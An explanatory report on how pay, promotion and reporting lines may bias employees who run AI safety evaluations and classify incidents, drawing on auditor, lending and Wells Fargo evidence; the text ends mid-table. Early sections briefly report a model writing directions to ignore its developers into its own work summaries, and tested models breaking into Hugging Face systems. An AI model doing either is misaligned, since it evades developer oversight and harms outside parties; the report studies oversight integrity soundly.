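# Career and pay pressures on the staff who measure AI safety

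## Who measures AI safety inside a company, and what a release means for them

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release, and monitor them afterwards. Much of this work falls to the companies' own employees, who run the tests, decide whether a strange event in the logs counts as a safety incident, and write the reports that executives read before approving a launch. Here, "measurement staff" means all of these employees, whatever their job titles.

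Staff who measure AI safety inside a company have a salary, a manager, a career and often shares in the company. A launch-linked stake is anything they gain when a product comes out on time or lose when it is late. Such stakes could change their safety measurements, and outsiders would find this hard to detect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of an evaluation, or "whether negative findings were softened or withheld".

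### What measurement staff produce

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do, and its result informs a decision about the model's release or safeguards. A simple one might give the model fifty hacking exercises on a sealed-off computer and count how many it solves. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) write in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that safety evaluations also inform the decision to continue training. OpenAI runs evaluations throughout training and deployment, as it explains in *How we think about safety and alignment*.

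Employees who classify incidents have to decide whether a reported, unplanned event counts as a safety incident and how severe it was. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe a model that wrote instructions into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI identified 27 affected summaries, a count that required someone to decide what made a summary "affected".

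How a company classifies an event matters as much as how many events it counts. In 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI handled this as a security incident. OpenAI saw a separate episode as a research finding, according to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, an article on the technology news site TNW. The article cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known of that episode for weeks and kept it hidden. OpenAI has signed a European code of practice that allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, but that deadline may never apply to an event classified as research.

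Evaluations and incident records can both serve as evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that the risk of deploying a system in a particular setting is acceptable. Engineers have long written safety cases for safety-critical industries such as nuclear power, but AI companies do not yet do so. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described them as "an aspirational north star". AI companies currently publish system cards, which accompany new models, and broader risk reports.

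A safety performance indicator is a figure that staff track over time to see whether an assumption in a safety case still holds. The term is familiar from work on self-driving vehicles. If the argument for releasing a model assumes that monitoring software catches 95 of every 100 harmful sessions, the weekly catch rate is an indicator, and a fall to 80 means the argument needs rewriting. OpenAI could include such figures in the documentation it keeps under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers why the company accepts a risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

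### From a test score to a release decision

Suppose a model solves 34 of 50 hacking exercises, and the company decided beforehand that solving 33 suggests a dangerous level of skill. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI has published enough of its procedure to show who would handle such a result.

The evaluation team gets the model first. In August 2026, while denying a press report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, OpenAI said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain (TNW, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Before any score exists, an evaluation team makes choices such as which tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets, work that specialists call elicitation. Poor elicitation gives a capable model a low score,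 so OpenAI treats a one-time result as a lower bound on ability. The team then has to grade the results, which includes deciding whether a model that found a security flaw but failed to exploit it solved the exercise.

Next, staff compare the score with the level fixed in advance. Crossing that level does not decide the result by itself, because OpenAI's staff also consider attacks by human experts, outside evaluations and whether the test itself was sound. They then make "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A score of 34 could therefore be reported as "threshold reached", as "cannot rule it out", or as a doubtful score from a flawed test. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold merely because it could not rule this out, which is the cautious choice. Staff still have a lot of room for judgment, and it may be growing. In February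 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The result then goes to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of safety leaders from across the company. OpenAI says the group's recommendations range from approval to a request for more evaluation or stronger protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. A model that reaches the "High" level cannot be released until safeguards sufficiently reduce the associated risk, so the difference between 32 and 34 can delay a launch.

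Incidents can also affect release decisions, through a different process. Automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or journalists may flag a possible incident. OpenAI's staff then follow an internal response plan to decide whether it qualifies as a safety incident and how severe it was; the public framework does not include the severity scale. Since September 2026 OpenAI has also had a procedure for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Any employee may flag a case, and safety and alignment teams review it. Fried and Sabin report that a case judged ready for disclosure should become public within six business days and one needing a minor investigation within twelve, while complex cases take longer. An employee who wants to disclose an incident and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. Investigations of serious incidents inform OpenAI's risk assessments, so an event that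 staff never class as serious is less likely to affect the next release.

Anthropic has a shorter chain for its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. The research organisation GovAI welcomed the reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but noted that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

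One person may hold several of these formally separate functions, so someone who tests models may later have to investigate what the tests missed. In October 2026 Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, described their old jobs in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Wang had co-led the programme on safety cases. Balesni had worked on evaluations and on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak had been the technical contact in that investigation for METR, an independent evaluator.

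### Pay, promotion and the reporting line

The timing of a release can affect these people's pay. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness to identify and evaluate the risks of its most advanced models, at up to $555,000 a year plus equity (CIOL, 2025). The equity gives the holder a direct interest in the company's commercial success. Anthropic doesn't allow the external reviewers of a Risk Report, or anyone above them in their own organisation's reporting chain, to have a financial interest in Anthropic. Its drafting procedure sets no such condition for the employees who write the report.

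Promotion decisions can create the same pressure as a bonus formula, but less visibly. An evaluator might be due for promotion in March, under a manager who has promised a new model by February. In January the evaluator asks for two more weeks to look into an odd result. The manager may grant them and still remember in March who caused the delay. A colleague who ran the same test and ignored the odd result will have caused no delay. Both can learn from this that asking for more time may hurt their chances of promotion.

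The remaining channel is the reporting line, the chain of managers who direct, assess and pay an employee. In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly leaving, and an executive in charge of both the research and the safety teams was to take over the role (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). When a safety team asks for more time, an executive in that position is also responsible for the researchers waiting to ship. The arrangement may bring safety staff closer to the people building the models, which has advantages, but it also means that one person settles disagreements between the two teams.

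Pressure through any of these channels can distort a measurement in different ways. An evaluator might falsify the result by writing 31 in the report when the logged figure is 34. This is fraud, and anyone who compares the report with the log can find it.

Selective effort is harder to catch. Suppose the grading software made six mistakes in the fifty exercises, three in each direction, so that its total of 34 is still correct. The evaluator, surprised by a score above the threshold, rereads only the exercises marked as solved, finds the three that the model had failed, and corrects them. Each correction is right, but the score drops to 31, which is too low because nobody reread the exercises marked as failed.

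An evaluator may also judge in good faith and still lean one way. Suppose the model found the flaw in a test but did not quite exploit it. An evaluator who hopes for a launch may sincerely count that run as a failure by the model, while someone with no stake in the launch would count it as a success. The evaluator is not lying, so a rule against dishonesty would not prevent this, and it would not prevent the rereading either.

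### Why effort moves to speed

The standard economic account of selective effort comes from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) modelled an employee with several tasks. In a simple version there are two, speed and accuracy. The employer cannot see how much effort goes into each, only a noisy measure of the results, and pays

wage = β + α₁ × (measured speed) + α₂ × (measured accuracy),

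where β is a fixed salary and the two α's are the rewards for each task. The employee tires according to total effort, however it is divided, and dislikes uncertain pay.

The employee then spends each hour on whichever of speed and accuracy earns more. If α₁ is larger than α₂, every hour goes to speed, and the employer gets both only by setting the two rewards equal. Raising the reward for accuracy is expensive because accuracy is hard to observe. A large α₂ on a very noisy measure makes the employee's income depend on luck, and the employer has to compensate with extra pay, which grows with α₂² times the variance of the noise. As accuracy gets harder to measure, the best α₂ shrinks towards zero, and if the employer cannot do without accuracy, α₁ has to shrink with it. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that a flat salary can be best even when speed is easy to measure, provided that the employee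 will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

Suppose an evaluator has ten days before a release. Each test takes a day to run and another day to check, so the evaluator can finish five checked tests or ten unchecked ones. Suppose also that each test finished on time is worth $300 to the evaluator, in bonus or in better prospects. A day of checking earns $1,000 of credit, but only if a manager notices the error it prevented, which happens one time in twenty, so the average is $50 a day.

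| How the ten days go | Reward for speed | Average reward for checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tests, all checked | $1,500 | $250 | $1,750 |
| Ten tests, none checked | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |

The evaluator runs ten tests. If one unchecked result in five is wrong, about two of the ten results are false, and the company does not know which. For a day of checking to pay as well as a day of testing, the credit for a noticed error would have to rise to $6,000. Even then, an evaluator who spent five days checking would get nothing for it about three times in four. If neither activity earns anything extra, the two plans pay the same, and the evaluator can choose between them out of professional pride.

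In the simple model, employees may enjoy working but do not mind which task they work on, so even a small reward for speed shifts all their effort to speed. Many safety researchers, however, took the job because they care about the answer. Someone who cares specifically about accuracy would resist a small reward and perhaps a fairly large one. The reward would still pull them toward speed, but how strongly is an empirical question. The model also assumes that the employer wants accurate results. It covers only how employees divide their effort, not whether having a stake in the result also changes what an honest person sees in an ambiguous transcript.

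Some of the missing evidence comes from two older cases outside AI. At Boeing, employees did certification work on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and at the bank Wells Fargo, staff under sales targets opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Boeing's delegated staff acted with the regulator's legal authority, which an AI company's evaluators lack. Investigators could ask Wells Fargo customers whether an account was genuine, but there may never be such a clear test of a judgment that a model falls just short of a dangerous threshold.

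## How much a personal stake changes a professional judgment

Two honest people can read the same evidence differently when one of them wants a particular result. Psychologists call this self-serving bias. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) describe an early demonstration in *Creating Convergence* that used a task much like incident classification. In 1954, Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril had students from Princeton and Dartmouth watch a contentious football game between their universities and count the rule violations. Each team's supporters counted fewer violations by their own side than the opposing supporters did.

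Babcock and Loewenstein built their own experiments around a lawsuit. Two students read the same 27 pages about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. One played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Before they negotiated, each guessed what a judge with the same file had awarded, and a close guess earned money or course credit. Across the experiments, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice the defendants'. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) attribute the gap to selective evaluation of information. An evaluator who rereads only the surprising test results makes a similar mistake.

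Warning people about the bias did not reduce it. Students who were told about it expected their opponents to show it but thought they were immune. Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. Babcock and colleagues paired up 98 business students and had half the pairs do this before guessing. Plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average in pairs that made no list, and $4,676 more in pairs that did. The share of pairs who failed to settle was 35% without the list and 4% with it.

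An evaluator could do something similar by writing down the reasons why a score might be too low before signing off on it. This would take a few minutes and may well help, but the evidence is too weak to count on a fourfold improvement. The instructions also told plaintiffs that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and told defendants the reverse, so some students may have just followed the hint. The sample was also small, and the standard error implies that the remaining gap could plausibly have been anything from zero to about $17,000.

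### Auditors, and agents with a reason to be accurate

Auditors, unlike litigants, are supposed to be impartial, so Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman saw them as the natural people to test in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010). The researchers gave 139 professionals at one of the four largest US accounting firms five short cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company in the case had hired them, and half read that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

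The effect of eight percentage points is moderate but uncertain, because the published statistics are compatible with anything from about half a point to fifteen points. The auditors had almost nothing at stake, though, since the cases were hypothetical and they did not have to defend their answers to anyone. They also had good reason to be careful. All of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". They rejected the company's accounts nearly three quarters of the time, but how often they did so still depended on who had hired them.

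In an AI evaluation, the number of ambiguous cases probably matters as much as the strength of the bias. The model that solved 34 of fifty hacking exercises was measured against a danger threshold of 33. If ten of its fifty runs were as ambiguous as the auditors' cases, an eight-percentage-point bias would lower the score by 0.8 of an exercise. That could change the result for a score right at the threshold but would rarely matter elsewhere. If all fifty were that ambiguous, the same bias would lower the score by four, from 34 to 30. This calculation is crude, since nobody has measured the bias among AI evaluators.

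Moore and colleagues also tested a possible remedy by having half the auditors work out their own figure before seeing the company's, while the other half saw the company's figure first. The order made no detectable difference. However, both groups already knew whom they were working for, so the experiment did not test whether it would help to work out a figure before the auditors learned of their stake.

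In an experiment called "Bribing the Self", Uri Gneezy and co-authors varied when advisers learned of a personal stake. The advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission if they recommended a particular one. Those who learned of the commission before assessing the investments gave more biased advice than those who learned of it after looking at both. *Mis-Nudging Morality*, a later paper on workplace ethics, cites the experiment as evidence that changing the order of information can reduce self-serving behaviour, but warns that not all such interventions succeed. An employee who owns shares cannot forget about them while grading, but can grade without knowing how close the running total is to the threshold.

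The auditor experiment did not show what had swayed the auditors, or whether a reward for accuracy would have prevented it. Moore and colleagues ran a second experiment with 112 people from around two universities in Pittsburgh, who traded a company called E-Settle in groups of four. Each group had a buyer and a seller, each advised by their own agent. After giving their advice, the agents were told to write down the most impartial valuation they could, which only the experimenter would see. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent whose valuation came within $3 million of that figure earned an extra $3.

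The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, so paying for accuracy did not remove the bias. We can't tell whether it reduced the bias, because every agent got the same offer. A payment larger than $3 might have had more effect.

How the agents earned the rest of their pay made no detectable difference. Some received a flat fee, some received a share of the gains from a good price, and some could hope for further business from their client. This is weak evidence that pay is harmless, because there were only about nine agents in each combination of role and pay, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. But the agents on a flat fee still favoured their client, even though they gained nothing by it. Moving measurement staff to a flat salary would therefore probably not make them neutral if they still thought of the product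 team as their client.

A third experiment, with another 112 people, gave every agent a flat fee and varied how well they knew their clients. Sellers' agents again gave higher estimates than buyers' agents, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million, so the basic result held up. Spending a few minutes getting to know the client did not significantly strengthen the bias. The bias averaged $1.4 million among agents who never met their client and $3.5 million among the others, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance in a group of 56, so it offers little guidance on where evaluators should sit.

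The agents knew that their role had affected them, but they had little idea how much. Buyers' agents in the second experiment thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. In the third experiment, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the expert figure, but only 25% were. A manager who asks evaluators how much the launch date influenced them should therefore expect sincere answers that are much too low. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals can become compromised without noticing.

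Another possible explanation for the private valuations is that the agents wanted to stay consistent with the advice they had just given in public. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility and point out that working professionals would feel the same pull even more strongly. For example, an evaluator who has told a planning meeting that a model looked fine has a reason to keep thinking so.

### What pay by volume did to lending

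The sums in these experiments were a few dollars. Banks offer evidence with real pay at stake, and researchers can check a loan officer's judgment of risk within a year or two by seeing whether the borrower repays.

Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a pilot at one of the largest US commercial banks. Throughout 2004, the bank paid its small-business loan officers in New England a fixed salary. In January 2005, it cut the salaries of about half of them by 20% and added a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the dollar value of the loans they made, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how fast they decided. Management hoped the officers would seek out new customers. The study compares how the two groups changed from 2004 to 2005, using data on more than 30,000 applications and over 130 officers.

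Officers on the new scheme approved a larger share of their applications, though they did not bring in more applications or better ones. The number of loans rose by 31% and the average loan size by 15%, and officers quite often lent more than the customer had asked for. They also reached decisions about three days sooner. Defaults rose by 24%, from roughly four loans in a hundred to five.

The loans looked as safe as before on paper, since neither the borrowers' credit scores nor the average risk rating that officers assigned after interviewing applicants had fallen. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers overlooked bad signs that did not appear in the application file, such as concerns from the interview. Outside credit scores had predicted defaults well but stopped doing so for this group, partly because the officers were now making loans of a size that the old statistics did not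 cover. This result is uncomfortable for anyone who tracks a safety performance indicator, because the officers' average rating stayed level while the loans became riskier.

The bank had two safeguards, but neither prevented the rise in defaults. An officer lost the bonus if reviewers found more than 5% of the approvals unsatisfactory, and each loan needed the agreement of a small committee that included the branch manager, whose own prospects depended on sound lending. A likely reason they failed is that the committee relied on the officer's account of the applicant, so it could check the reasoning but not what the officer had left out. The bank ended the scheme because its risk-management division, which watched the default figures every month, advised it to do so early in 2006.

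The bank assigned officers according to which of two personnel systems, left over from a merger, they were already on, not at random. The two groups had looked alike in 2004, which makes the comparison fairly convincing, but it covers only one division of one bank for one year. Some of the extra defaults also came from lending larger amounts, which is a different fault from misjudging risk.

Cole, Kanz and Klapper dealt with the assignment problem by running an experiment. They hired loan officers in India to assess real applications, set the pay scheme for each session themselves, and collected 14,675 decisions. As Agarwal and Ben-David had found, officers whose pay rewarded volume approved more applications, and the quality of their loans fell. These officers also gave applicants better risk ratings, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The ratings still predicted default under every pay scheme,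 so the officers were assessing risk, but their assessments had shifted toward approval.

Reputation, as well as money, can affect what bank staff report. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) used a commercial bank's internal reports to show that loan officers held back bad news about a borrower when it reflected badly on their own ability. When officers expected a colleague to take over the borrower soon, they reported more bad news, and more accurately, because their careers would suffer more if the successor uncovered the problem than if they reported it themselves. An evaluator who approved last year's model has a similar reason to play down signs that the approval was a mistake.

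### Changing the inputs until the answer changed

In all these cases, the people with a stake were judging something ambiguous. The obvious way to take that judgment away from them is to have software calculate a score and to fix the passing mark in advance. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) uses complete records from a large European bank that had such a system. The records cover 242,011 consumer loan applications, handled by 5,634 officers from May 2008 to June 2010. Of all the field studies, this one most resembles the situation of measurement staff, because the officers produced the measurement themselves.

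An officer typed in the applicant's income, costs, assets and debts. The software combined these with personal details, an outside credit score and any history with the bank, and returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). Until the end of 2008 it automatically rejected any application rated worse than 14. The officer could not overrule a rejection, but could change an input and ask for a new rating as often as necessary. The bank's official records kept only the last attempt, but officers generally did not know that one risk-management system kept them all.

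Loan officers could earn a bonus of up to 25% of salary, which depended on the volume and terms of the loans but not on whether customers repaid. Getting an application approved was worth about twenty times as much to an officer as improving an already acceptable rating by one step. Managers also ranked the officers at least weekly.

In January 2009, worried about the economy, the bank tightened the limit from 14 to 11 but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. Four months later, one officer handled an application for a €4,000 loan.

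| Time | Debts entered | Monthly income entered | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03:24 pm | €23,000 | €1,900 | 12 | Software rejects |
| 4:14:28 pm | €23,000 | €1,950 | 12 | Software rejects |
| 4:15:00 pm | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Officer rejects |
| 4:15:31 pm | €19,000 | €1,950 | 12 | Software rejects |
| 4:16:23 pm | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Loan goes through |

The extra €50 of income might be a genuine correction, but the changes to the debts are harder to explain that way. The officer entered €10,000, apparently reconsidered and entered €19,000, saw the rejection, and went back to €10,000 less than a minute later. The official record would show an ordinary loan with a rating of 11.

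One striking example proves little about five thousand officers, and people do retype figures for innocent reasons. Berg and colleagues needed a way to tell correction from manipulation, and the change of limit gave them the first part of it. If applicants with a rating of 12 simply had messier finances, officers would have needed extra attempts for them in both periods. The average number of attempts looked like this:

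| Rating at the first attempt | Attempts when the limit was 14 | Attempts when the limit was 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

The jump comes between ratings of 14 and 15 under the old limit, and between 11 and 12 under the new one. The customers with a rating of 12 were the same sort of people as before, but they were now past the limit, and officers tried harder with them.

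Officers who made repeated attempts may have been looking for honest mistakes in a rejected application, just as an evaluator has good reason to recheck a surprising score. The second part of the test therefore compared default rates. Loans that reached the limit after several attempts defaulted more often than those that got there in one or two, which would not be expected if officers were only correcting errors. Among loans that ended exactly at the new limit of 11, 10.1% of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, against 7.8% of those with one or two. Under the old limit, the figures were 12.2% and 7.1%. Extra attempts made no significant difference for loans well inside the limit, where officers had no need to improve the rating.

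Other details point the same way. Default was more common when the attempts followed each other quickly, which left little time to check documents. It was also more common when the officer had lowered the recorded figure for the applicant's debts or costs. An officer needed paperwork to add income but could reduce the debt figure by leaving a debt out.

In the published version of their study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) describe the manipulation as widespread among the officers. Those with poor sales did more of it towards the end of the year. The researchers estimate that the incentives lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points, a large amount for a bank. They advise banks either to remove the skewed incentive or to have robust procedures for detecting misreported data.

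All the officers in this study earned volume bonuses, so the study cannot show how much retyping would have occurred without the bonuses. Some officers may have wanted to help a customer or avoid the bottom of the weekly ranking. The bank's precautions were also fairly weak. It checked a random sample of the paperwork afterwards, and officers who manipulated data ran some risk of discovery, but nobody monitored the number of attempts.

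Even so, a capability test closely resembles the loan officer's case. An evaluator who can't change the threshold or the scoring software may still control the elicitation and choose which runs to discard as faulty. If a model scores just over the limit, the evaluator can find a plausible problem with the setup and rerun the test, while the same problem may go unnoticed if the model scores just under. A reader who sees only the final run can't tell which happened. The evaluator's temptation is the reverse of the loan officer's, since an evaluator with a launch to protect wants a low score, and weak elicitation is enough to produce one.

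### Whether more discretion means more bias

None of the studies here deliberately gave some professionals more room for judgment than others and measured the difference in bias. People who write about conflicts of interest often assume that bias grows with discretion, which is plausible. Moore and colleagues gave auditors cases that were ambiguous by design, but did not compare them with clear-cut ones.

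The best evidence comes from the European bank's data. The officers had no discretion over the decision but some over the inputs, and the inputs that changed were the ones they controlled. When an application failed at the first attempt, the score based on income, costs, assets and debts rose by the last attempt, while the scores based on personal details, the outside credit agency and past dealings with the bank did not change significantly. Officers also made fewer attempts for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on records the officers could not change.

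A strict rule helps with the decisions it covers, but it shifts pressure to the ones it leaves open. If a company replaces "use your judgment" with "a score of 33 or more counts as dangerous", anyone with a stake in the result has more reason to influence the choices that determine the score. However, in the American pilot scheme, the officers became biased by paying less attention to their own impressions and more to the credit scores. Taking judgment out of a safety evaluation could do similar harm if the evaluator's unease about a strange transcript was the most informative part of the evaluation.

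### The objection that safety staff are different

The evidence from banks may well exaggerate the problem for AI safety staff. Loan officers took a job selling loans, whereas people who join an AI company's safety team have usually chosen it because they worry about what AI might do, and many of them could earn as much building the models. It seems unfair to assume that they would skew a result for a bonus.

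The record of AI companies gives some support for this. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, note that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, and that Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. The researchers in these cases seem to have reported what they found and suffered for it, and the companies introduced the distortion afterwards.

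The same cases show why careful hiring may not be enough. A company can recruit people who care about safety and then lose the ones who raise concerns. Those who stay will on average have found fewer problems or objected less to them, even if no one changes their mind. Unless the company also protects people who report problems, how committed its staff were when hired is a poor guide to what the team will be like five years later.

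Auditors provide a partial test of the objection. Their training and professional rules demand independence, and the ones Moore and colleagues studied had just watched their former employer collapse in a scandal. Their judgments were still biased, regardless of age or years of experience. The pattern extends beyond finance. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat reported differently after an experiment changed who chose and paid them. The problem can also persist without a bonus, since optimistic financial analysts have tended to have better careers. But auditors and analysts don't usually choose their work because they fear a catastrophe, and someone who does might resist these pressures more.

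Caring about safety can also be a personal stake. An employee who believes that AI is dangerous, and that their own company is the most responsible of those building it, has a sincere reason to want that company to stay ahead. Holding back its model for a month could seem to help a less careful rival, so the employee may lean towards approval without thinking of their shares. Another employee, who has warned for years that models would soon reach a dangerous level, may be a little too ready to find that this one has. The flat-fee agents in the E-Settle experiments similarly leaned towards their side, though they had no money to gain from it.

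How these motives balance out in a real safety team is unknown, but a company could test this fairly easily. It could give its evaluators the same set of borderline transcripts, tell a randomly chosen half of the evaluators that the runs came from a model due for release next week, and tell the rest that they came from an old model already withdrawn. If the two groups graded alike, that would suggest selection matters more than the bank studies indicate. The test would need many transcripts, since a bias the size of the auditors' would be easy to miss in a small team, and the company would have to tell the evaluators about the deception afterwards.

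## Writing the rules for classifying incidents: the Wells Fargo case

A company can limit its staff's discretion by writing down in advance what counts as a serious incident. The US bank Wells Fargo had detailed rules for handling allegations that its employees had opened accounts without customers' consent. In 2014, the staff who applied those rules sent about one allegation in sixteen to the bank's investigators. Consultants later identified about 1.9 million potentially unauthorized accounts from 2013 to 2016.

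Two long documents describe what happened. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) presents the results of an investigation that the bank's independent directors ordered and that drew on 100 interviews. The *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (January 2025) contains the rules for classifying incidents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates US national banks, issued the decision against the risk officer whose team applied those rules. The officer disputes many of its findings, and a settlement has since replaced the accompanying order. Most of the figures below come from the bank's own records, so they are more reliable than the regulator's conclusions about what the officer knew or intended.

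### Sales goals and what employees did to meet them

Wells Fargo's retail arm, the Community Bank, had more than 6,000 branches and judged its employees largely by how many products they sold. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250. The bonus rose to $500 for about eleven sales a day and $800 for about thirteen. Managers ranked branches and regions against each other, and some phoned their subordinates several times a day to ask about sales. People inside the bank called the goals "50/50 plans" because its leaders expected only half the regions to meet them.

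Some employees met their goals by opening accounts and ordering cards that customers had not asked for. Others moved a customer's money from an existing account into a new one to make the new one look active, a practice called simulated funding. They did this partly because the bank tracked how many new accounts received more than a token deposit, and at times gave no sales credit for an account until it held $100. This quality check should have exposed worthless accounts, but it gave employees a reason to disguise them. The head of the Arizona region told a district manager to stay close to the required funding rate of 87.5%, and warned of the "opportunity costs" of having every account funded. Staff could respond the same way to a safety performance indicator with a published minimum.

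Lawyers for the Wells Fargo directors read 1,341 records of investigations that had ended with an employee's dismissal or resignation. Employees often blamed sales pressure for what they had done, but seldom mentioned bonuses. The lawyers did not pick the records at random, and they deliberately over-represented managers. Employees may also have found it easier to admit to fear than to greed. Still, the directors thought the pattern fitted their other evidence. If they were right, abolishing the bonuses but keeping the rankings and the phone calls would have left most of the pressure in place. An AI evaluator on a flat salary may likewise feel pressure from a manager who asks every morning whether the results are ready.

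Every year the bank fired about 1% of the Community Bank's workforce for this kind of misconduct. John Stumpf, the chief executive, and other leaders took the figure as good news, since it seemed to show that 99% of employees behaved well. But the figure included only the employees the bank caught, and the number caught depended on how the bank looked for them.

### How staff sorted the allegations

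Wells Fargo's Sales and Service Conduct Oversight Team received allegations from customers, managers and an ethics hotline. The hotline supplied about 80% of them in 2015. The team sent the most serious allegations straight to Corporate Investigations, the department that investigated employees, and handled the rest itself using written criteria for each type. For example, if someone reported that an employee had opened a checking or savings account without permission, the team looked at how many of that employee's new accounts lacked a customer's signature.

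| Share of the employee's new accounts without a signature | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Under 15%, with no customer complaints | Closed the allegation as a non-issue |
| 15% to 40% | Closed it and emailed the employee's managers to recommend training |
| Over 40%, or more than 100 accounts | Telephoned some of the employee's customers |

Suppose an employee had opened 250 accounts and 90 of them, or 36%, had no signature. At that rate, the allegation would have ended with an email about training to managers who had sales goals of their own, and nobody would have asked the customers anything. Missing signatures were also a poor guide to missing consent, because an employee who forged signatures would look better than one who forgot to collect them. The risk officer's own expert witness said that nothing would stop an employee from forging a signature.

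When an allegation did reach the telephone stage, which the bank called polling, the team spoke to at most five randomly chosen customers who had opened the same type of product. It generally needed three of them to confirm the problem before it referred the case to Corporate Investigations.

This sounds like a reasonable demand for evidence, but it misses most offenders. Suppose an employee opened 30% of these accounts without permission, and all five customers answer correctly. The chance that at least three of them report an unauthorized account is

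10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16,

where the three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five confirmations. An employee who had abused nearly a third of these customers would therefore escape referral about five times in six.

| Share of accounts that are unauthorized | Chance of three or more confirmations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 41% |
| 20% | 6% | 67% |
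| 30% | 16% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% |

The real chances were probably lower, because some customers would not have noticed the extra account and others may have been hard to reach. The directors' lawyers found that some employees had entered false telephone numbers to keep the bank from surveying dissatisfied customers, and one branch manager's scheme removed at least 192 numbers. The rules made an exception for falsified records, and the team referred a case at once if polling confirmed even one.

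Requiring three confirmations did protect innocent employees. If one customer in twenty wrongly denies having agreed to an account, an honest employee has a 23% chance of at least one false accusation in five calls, but only about a 0.1% chance of three or more. The bank could have kept most of this protection by treating one confirmation as a reason to make more calls. If the team had called another twenty customers after any single confirmation, and referred the case when at least three of them also confirmed, it would have referred about 80% of employees for whom 30% of accounts were unauthorized, and about 2% of honest employees. The extra calls would have cost far less than the $3 billion the bank later paid to settle with the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

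In 2014, the team received 10,964 allegations that did not go straight to Corporate Investigations, and it referred 693 of them, or 6.3%. The year before, it had referred 641 of 10,316. One bank document may put the 2014 total nearer 8,000, which would raise the share only to about 9%. A low share alone does not prove that the rules were bad, because hotline reports can be mistaken or malicious. To find out whether they were, the bank would have needed to reinvestigate a random sample of the allegations it had closed, which is the kind of check blind re-grading is meant to provide.

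### Thresholds that fixed the answer

The team also searched the bank's data for signs of simulated funding, without waiting for complaints. The rules for this search changed several times.

| Period | Whom the search flagged | Employees flagged per month |
|---|---|---|
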